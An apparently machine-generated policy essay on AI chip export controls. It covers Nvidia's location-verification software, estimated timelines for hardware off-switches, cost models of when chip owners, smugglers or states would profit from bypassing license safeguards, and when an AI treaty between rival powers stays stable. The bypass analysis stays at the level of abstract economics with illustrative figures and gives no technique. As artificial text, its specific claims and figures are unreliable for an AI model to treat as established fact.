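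The software was optional for customers at first. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that these companies can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Three days later, Jensen Huang told Scott's committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

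The software should make some kinds of smuggling harder. Dummy servers like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme might fool a visitor, but they could not produce a signed statement from a genuine chip. The smugglers could still try to relay statements from the real chips in China, so the software's effectiveness depends largely on how well it verifies location.

Coverage is a larger problem. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. If all of these were frontier AI chips, they would make up about 0.5 percent of the world's total. The new requirement will raise the share, but a smuggler who receives chips through a shell company can choose not to install the program. A chip without Fleet Intelligence disappears from Nvidia's dashboard but keeps computing, whereas a chip under an operating license would eventually stop if it lost contact. Nvidia could refuse to sell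 that customer more chips, but someone would have to make that decision, and it would not affect the chips already delivered.

Nvidia already has several parts of a licensing system. It can identify a chip, check its firmware and estimate its location. The missing parts are a meter and a mechanism that halts the chip, both protected against removal by the owner.

### How long an off-switch would take

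Ansari's April 2026 survey gives two reasons to expect a long wait for remote disabling. It rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, and remote disablement as politically speculative. The Chip Security Act supports the political rating, because even though it passed its committee unanimously, it includes a clause to reassure people that it does not require a kill switch.

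Published estimates of the engineering time vary with how strong the safeguard must be. The dates below assume serious work begins in December 2026.

| What engineers would build | Estimated time | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware license check, proof of concept (Petrie) | 3 months | March 2027 |
| Firmware license check, more robust version (Petrie) | 6 months | June 2027 |
| Tamper-evident seals and cameras (Petrie and Aarne) | 1 to 3 years | Late 2027 to late 2029 |
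| Hardened security module on each chip (CNAS) | 18 months to 4 years | Mid-2028 to late 2030 |
| Safeguard within the AI chip, including time for new chips to displace old ones (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7 to 7.9 years | August 2030 to late 2034 |

These estimates come from researchers who favor exploring the technology, and no chipmaker has committed to such a schedule. The firmware figures leave out the time it takes to install the code, and only the last estimate includes the years it takes to replace older hardware.

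A government could therefore have a basic off-switch on newly exported chips fairly soon if Nvidia, which controls the firmware, cooperated. A safeguard strong enough for a treaty between rival powers would take longer because it needs new chips.

Legal delays could push that back. If chipmakers did nothing until the Commerce Department required an enhanced mechanism, and the department used all the time the June amendment allows, serious work might not begin until December 2030. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, chips with a built-in safeguard would then displace older ones between August 2034 and late 2038.

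## Whether disabling still deters once the safeguard has been defeated

A safeguard that reaches most chips only in the 2030s will have to hold for years after that, while owners with a strong motive to defeat it study it. If one of them finds a bypass, that owner can run forbidden jobs without the chip being disabled, because the safeguard was also supposed to carry out the penalty. This differs from burglary, where someone who picks a lock can still go to prison because the penalty doesn't depend on the lock.

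Disabling can deter only owners who think their attempt to bypass the safeguard might fail. How much deterrence remains depends mainly on how reliable the bypass is and how fast owners can apply it to a whole fleet of chips.

### Denial and punishment

Around 1960, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to deter an attack. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens harm far greater than anything the attacker could gain. In deterrence by denial, the defender makes the attack likely to fail. As Zilincik and Sweijs recount in *Beyond deterrence* (2023), Snyder's model of denial was an army that could stop an invader from taking territory. The standard example of punishment was nuclear retaliation.

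Disabling a chip deters mostly by denial. A smuggler whose chips stop for lack of a license doesn't get the computing power he wanted, and a state that ruins its chips while trying to free them can't use them for a forbidden training run. Neither suffers much else. Disabling also punishes to some extent, because a lawful owner who tampers with a chip loses the permitted work it could have done. But that loss can never exceed the value of the chip, whereas a government can at least try to make an embargo large enough to outweigh any gain. Snyder wrote that "an absolutely sharp distinction" between denial and punishment was impossible, according to Yamashita in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*.

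Denial has advantages over punishment. Yamashita explains that a defender is more likely to carry out denial, and that its damage, though smaller, is easier for the attacker to estimate. Chip owners can make this estimate because they know roughly what losing a chip would cost. Zilincik and Sweijs add that a defender can demonstrate its ability to block an attack more easily than its willingness to punish one. They also point out that denial is still useful after deterrence has failed, because the same forces can fight the invader. Similarly, a license check that fails to deter a smuggler still stops the smuggled chips from working.

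The comparison with an army no longer holds once someone has a bypass, because an army can fight again after losing a battle, while a defeated safeguard can no longer block use of that chip.

A simple condition shows why this matters so much. Yamashita takes it from another American political scientist, Alexander George. An attacker is likely to hold back if

probability of a response × cost of the response > probability of no response × benefit of the attack.

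Ordinary sanctions depend on other governments to respond, whereas a self-disabling chip imposes its penalty only if the safeguard defeats the attack. A perfect bypass reduces the probability of that penalty to zero, so even an enormous penalty would not deter the attacker.

### What a bypass is worth to a lawful owner

Suppose an owner has *N* licensed chips. Each is worth *u* in permitted use over the rest of its life, and *g* more if the owner frees it. An attempt to free a chip succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise kills the chip. Before starting on the fleet, the owner has to develop the bypass, which costs *R* in research and ruins *K* other chips. The expected gain is

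*N*[*s*·*g* − (1 − *s*)·*u*] − *K*·*u* − *R*.

The part in square brackets is George's condition applied to a single chip, with 1 − *s* as the probability of a response.

Nobody has published reliable values for these quantities, so the figures here are illustrative. The owner has 100,000 chips, each worth $30,000 in permitted use and $20,000 more if freed from the safeguard. Developing the bypass costs $500 million and ruins 500 chips worth $15 million, for a total of $515 million.

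| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chips ruined in the fleet | Gain or loss on the fleet | After development costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | −$500 million | −$1.0 billion |
| 70% | 30,000 | +$500 million | About zero |
| 80% | 20,000 | +$1.0 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 99% | 1,000 | +$1.95 billion | +$1.4 billion |

The owner breaks even when the success rate is

[*u* + (*K*·*u* + *R*) ÷ *N*] ÷ (*u* + *g*) = 35,150 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 0.70.

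A safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to deter this owner. It has to ruin about three chips in ten.

A bypass is more worthwhile for the owner of a larger fleet because it has to be developed only once. With a million chips, the break-even rate falls to 61 percent. With fewer than 25,750, even a perfect bypass would not recover the $515 million. If research cost $1 billion, the budget of the secret private project that Petrie takes as his main opponent, the owner would need at least 50,750 chips to break even. The same safeguard therefore deters a mid-sized company much better than a large state or one of the biggest cloud companies.

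The calculation also changes once the research is finished. The research money has been spent whether or not the owner uses the bypass, so freeing chips makes sense whenever the success rate is above *u* ÷ (*u* + *g*), or 60 percent. An owner who hoped for 90 percent and achieved 65 would regret having started, but would still use the bypass because it recovers about $250 million.

An owner can also test the bypass before risking the fleet. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 50 or 99 percent. If the owner had to commit the whole fleet without knowing which, the average gain would be $210 million. If the owner can test the bypass on spare chips and stop after a bad result, the average gain rises to $460 million, and the worst outcome is losing the $515 million spent on development. The owner is then deterred only by the chance of wasting that money, because testing removes the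 risk of losing 50,000 chips.

These figures count only the extra commercial value of a freed chip. A government that wanted to train a forbidden model might value each freed chip at another $300,000, and would then break even at a success rate of about 11 percent. At that rate it would ruin roughly 89,000 chips to obtain 11,000 working ones, still more than the 10,000 that Petrie wants to keep out of unauthorized hands. The value of the ruined chips would hardly influence such a government, so the safeguard could stop it only by leaving it with too few working chips for its purpose.

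### Why a failed attempt has to ruin the chip

All of this assumes that a failed attempt permanently disables the chip. If the chip survived, the owner could try again, and an attack that works 30 percent of the time would defeat the safeguard on 97 percent of chips within ten tries, as long as each try was independent of the others. If a failed attempt does disable the chip, the owner loses an average of $15,000 on each licensed chip attacked this way.

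A license check gives people a reason to attack the chip, and a tamper response mainly helps by ensuring that a mistake during the attack can ruin it. Petrie tries to get a similar effect without explosives or fuses by placing the security circuits right beside the circuits that do the chip's work, so that any physical alteration risks damaging both.

Neither method helps if an error in the firmware, or in the rules the safeguard enforces, lets an owner run forbidden jobs without touching the hardware. Trying such a bypass would put no chips at risk, and an owner who found one that worked could use it on the whole fleet. Researchers have repeatedly defeated security features in commercial chips, including some that manufacturers had already fixed, so treaty negotiators should assume that someone will eventually find a bypass.

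Ansari argues that a state can alter individual chips in a specialized laboratory, but that altering thousands would be implausibly expensive even for a very capable state. He considers supply chain sabotage the more serious threat, because a flaw inserted during design or manufacturing could spread through an entire production run. In terms of the model, the saboteur's success rate would be close to 100 percent, and no chips would be lost in the attempt.

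### Smuggled chips have no permitted use to lose

The threat to disable a chip affects smugglers and thieves differently from a lawful owner. Once the license authority has refused to renew a smuggled chip's license, the chip is useless unless the smuggler can unlock it. The smuggler loses only the work if the attempt fails, and gains the chip's full value ($50,000 in the example) if it succeeds.

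For someone who already holds 100,000 locked chips, the expected gain is

*N*·*s*·(*u* + *g*) − *R*,

and the break-even success rate is only 10 percent. After the research is finished, any chance of success at all is worth taking if the attempts are cheap.

A smuggler who hasn't yet bought the chips, at $30,000 each, stands to lose as much from each failure as a lawful owner does, so the break-even rate returns to 70 percent. The safeguard can therefore discourage people from acquiring chips to smuggle, but it does little to discourage an attack on chips they already have. Someone who steals chips pays nothing for them, so the safeguard does little to deter them even before the theft.

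Licensing would probably also lower the black-market price, since few buyers want a processor that may stop within a week. The lower price would hurt ordinary thieves but help a well-funded group working on a bypass, because the group could buy locked chips cheaply. At $5,000 a chip, it would break even if it unlocked 20 percent of them. Governments would therefore have a good reason to recover and destroy locked chips, even though the chips no longer work. Aarne and Petrie want owners to hand over failed devices for the same reason.

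Disabling deters smugglers almost entirely by denial. It works if the bypass is too expensive to develop or frees too few chips. If the bypass is cheap and reliable, the safeguard no longer deters them.

### When inspectors find a fleet that is partly free

A lawful owner with a reliable bypass still has to apply it to one chip after another, unless the flaw is in the firmware. In the meantime, the rest of the fleet still needs licenses. If the owner has freed a share *a* of the chips when inspectors discover the bypass, the authority can refuse to license the others, whose permitted use is worth

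(1 − *a*)·*N*·*u*.

For the fleet of 100,000, the figures are as follows.

| Share of chips already freed | Extra value of the freed chips | Value the authority can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $2.97 billion |
| 25% | $500 million | $2.25 billion |
| 60% | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 90% | $1.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 100% | $2.0 billion | Nothing |

An owner caught before freeing 60 percent of the fleet loses more from the refusal than it gains from the freed chips. Including development costs raises this threshold to about 70 percent. Both percentages are the same as before because the owner again gains the extra value of some chips and loses the permitted use of the rest.

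The value of an inspection depends heavily on when it takes place. A workshop that could free 5,000 chips a month would free 1 percent of the fleet in about six days, 60 percent in a year and all of it in 20 months. With only 1 percent freed, inspectors who examined 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that had been opened, provided that the opening left a visible trace. An inspection in the second month could therefore do more than a much more thorough one in the second year.

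The owner would try to keep the opened chips out of the sample. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats on domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because others might report it. Physical tampering would have to leave little trace, or involve no more chips than the company could plausibly report as lost. These constraints limit the scale of the cheating, but perhaps not by much. Petrie and Aarne also mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars pass emissions tests they should have failed.

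Permanently refusing licenses also gives the owner a reason to attack the rest of the fleet. While the remaining chips are licensed, an attack with a 30 percent success rate isn't worth trying on them, because it loses an average of $15,000 per chip. After a permanent refusal, those chips, like smuggled ones, are worth nothing to the owner unless freed, so the same attack gains an average of $15,000 per chip.

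To avoid this, the authority could make clear that it will restore the licenses if the owner hands over the freed chips, which gives the locked ones some value again. For example, if the owner thinks there is an even chance of getting the licenses back, each locked chip is still worth about $15,000. If an attack succeeds 30 percent of the time and yields $50,000 when it does, the owner would gain nothing on average by giving up that $15,000 to try it. The authority could also take physical custody of the chips, but only where a government lets inspectors do so.

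If a flaw let the owner free every chip in the fleet overnight, before anyone could inspect them, the threat of withholding licenses would no longer deter, because the owner would not need any of them. A defense against such a flaw has to slow the spread of the bypass as well as detect it.

### How much varied safeguards help

Mixing several kinds of security block on each chip, as Petrie recommends, would lower an attacker's success rate. Suppose an attack has a 90 percent chance of defeating each kind without killing the chip, and the chances are independent. With three kinds, the attack frees 73 percent of chips, just enough for the owner of 100,000 chips to profit. With four, it frees 66 percent and the owner loses money. The owner would probably also have to spend more on research, which would raise the share of chips the attack must free to break even.

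A manufacturer could also vary the safeguard between chips. If the fleet were split equally among four versions, each needing its own $515 million bypass, each group of 25,000 chips would be too small to repay the cost, even if the bypass worked perfectly.

However, engineers who defeat one version will learn a lot about the others. If each later bypass needed only $125 million of research and another 500 test chips, the total development cost would be $935 million. With a 99 percent success rate, the owner would still gain about $1.0 billion, compared with $1.4 billion for a uniform fleet, so variety would reduce the gain but no longer make the attack unprofitable. To deter the attack, the versions would have to differ in ways that make experience with one of little use against another, and the manufacturer would have to design and check every version. Giving each batch its own license key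 is cheaper, but it limits only the damage from a stolen key and doesn't stop an owner who has removed the license check.

A bypass also loses value as the chips age. Petrie and Aarne use data from Epoch AI to estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development within 2.7 to 3.9 years of the next generation going on sale. If the next generation has a safeguard without the old flaw, a violator has only those years to benefit from the freed chips. That may be too short for someone who wants a permanent commercial advantage, but it is far more than enough time to train one dangerous model.

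### Penalties that others impose

A chip owner who bypasses the safeguard can still face fines, trade sanctions or a refusal to sell them more chips. Other states can also drop their own limits in response. If others impose a penalty worth *P* with probability *q*, the expected gain from the bypass falls by *q*·*P*, however well the bypass works.

After a reliable bypass, nearly all the remaining deterrence has to come from outside the chip. With a 99 percent success rate, the owner in the example gains $1.4 billion, and the chips lost in the attempt on the fleet account for only $30 million of lost permitted use. A $5 billion penalty would make the project unprofitable if the owner thought the chance of receiving it was more than 29 percent.

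That brings back Iklé's difficulty, which automatic penalties were supposed to avoid. They still avoid it for clumsy attackers, who lose their chips whatever anyone decides, but not for the most capable attackers, who matter most in a treaty between major powers.

The likelihood of an outside penalty depends on who the violator is. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale from the 2024 CNAS report that describes three groups of chip owners. The first spend little on attacks and very much want to avoid discovery. The second will spend a lot but still want to hide their attacks. The third will spend a great deal and don't care whether anyone finds out. A company under domestic law usually belongs to the first or second group, and a court can fine it more than it gained. A state that has openly left a treaty belongs to the third, and has presumably already decided that it can live with the sanctions.

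Ansari's case for tamper evidence over perfect protection also depends on who the violator is. Against companies and criminal or other non-state groups, it is enough that a bypass costs more than following the rules. Against states, an attack has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later. The model supports the claim about companies, because one with fewer than about 26,000 chips would lose money even on a perfect bypass. The claim about states depends on what other states do with the evidence. If governments respond reliably to violations, tamper evidence may be enough. If they respond as they did in many of the cases Roberts studied, evidence won't deter much, but a self-disabling chip will help only until someone has a bypass.

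### When a treaty between two powers would hold

Aarne and Petrie's estimate of when a state would break a treaty comes from a simple model of two rival powers, in which keeping the treaty is worth 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth nothing. Let *v* be the value of winning, *c* the chance of a catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to break the treaty wins if there is no catastrophe. Neither state gains by breaking the treaty if

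*v*(1 − *c*)*w* < 1.

The treaty is therefore stable as long as *w* is less than 1 ÷ [*v*(1 − *c*)]. Recalculating this limit for several of Aarne and Petrie's assumptions gives the following results.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | The treaty holds if the first to break it has a chance of winning below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

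The first two rows agree with the published thresholds. Aarne and Petrie based the 10 percent figure on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and reasoned that the risk would be higher without international coordination. The result depends even more on how much a state values winning, as the third row shows.

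The inequality implies that the treaty is stable, whatever the chance of winning, if the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1 ÷ *v*. The analysis mistakenly gives this limit as 1 ÷ *v*, which is too pessimistic about the treaty when winning is worth less than 2 and too optimistic when it is worth more. If winning is worth 1.5, the correct limit is 33 percent rather than 67 percent. If it is worth 4, the correct limit is 75 percent rather than 25 percent.

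Assuming that losing is as bad as a catastrophe may also make the treaty look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to human rivals than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the limit in the second row would drop from 74 to 68 percent. A state that is already far ahead may not want to join at all. With an 80 percent chance of winning a race worth 1.5, it would prefer the treaty only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 17 percent. The weaker side could offer concessions to make the treaty more attractive.

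### Why enforced rules can make the treaty less stable

In this model, Aarne and Petrie's argument that enforced rules may be less stable than verification depends on *w*, the first violator's chance of winning. Verification keeps *w* fairly close to 50 percent because the other side can respond at once. If only one side bypasses enforced rules, *w* could rise well above that.

Suppose *w* is 60 percent with verification alone and 85 percent when the rules are enforced but only one state can bypass the enforcement. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, breaking the treaty is worth 0.81 to that state with verification alone and 1.15 with enforcement it can bypass. It would therefore keep the verified treaty but break the enforced one. Its advantage would be greater if it could also sign its own license renewals or refuse to sign its rival's.

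This comparison is a little unfair to enforced rules, because it assumes that the state already has a bypass. Most states won't, and until they do, they can't break the rules on their existing chips at all. The more realistic decision is whether to look for one. If a secret research program had a 20 percent chance of success, and failure left the treaty intact, starting it would be worth

0.2 × 1.15 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.03,

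before the cost of the research. That is a small gain, but each side would also fear that the other had started first. Enforced rules could thus lead to a hidden contest to defeat the safeguard, even between states that would have been content to keep the treaty. Some might refuse to sign for this reason.

The danger is much smaller if a bypass involves slow physical work on each chip. The rival would then have time to notice and respond, and *w* might be no higher than under verification. The greater danger is a firmware flaw that frees many chips at once, which Aarne and Petrie say is difficult to rule out.

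A treaty could reduce the advantage of a one-sided bypass by letting the other signatories release their own chips once they had proof of the bypass. The accused state couldn't have a vote, or it would block the release. But a state that wanted to escape the rules could then fabricate the proof, so the treaty would have to define what counts as evidence and who judges it. If release were quick, signatories could again free their chips within days, so enforced rules would become more like verification and the treaty would lose some of the assurance that made enforcement attractive.

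Verification also has a serious weakness, because each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips that it can turn to forbidden work as soon as the treaty fails. Aarne and Petrie warn that the resulting race could be extremely fast and dangerous. That danger may help hold the treaty together. If the race carried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 10 percent, the treaty would hold until the first violator had an 89 percent chance of winning, instead of 74 percent. But a government's miscalculation would also have worse consequences.

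### If a few hours were enough

Rules enforced by the chips themselves have an advantage over verification alone if a state could win decisively within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could retaliate. With the same values as before, if the first violator had a 95 percent chance of winning, breaking a verification-based treaty would be worth 1.28, so neither side could trust the other to keep it. Chips that blocked the forbidden work would at least force a violator to find a bypass first.

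Aarne and Petrie doubted in April 2025 that this was plausible. Governments would have to reassess it as AI systems improve, and a treaty meant to last for decades could not rely on that doubt remaining justified.

Even in this scenario, the threat of losing the chips would deter very little. A state that needs its chips for only a few hours won't care whether they ever work again, so *u* is close to zero and the state can accept a very high failure rate. It could also develop the bypass years in advance and wait. A safeguard that leaves it with too few working chips would stop it, as would an inspection that finds the preparations before it is ready.
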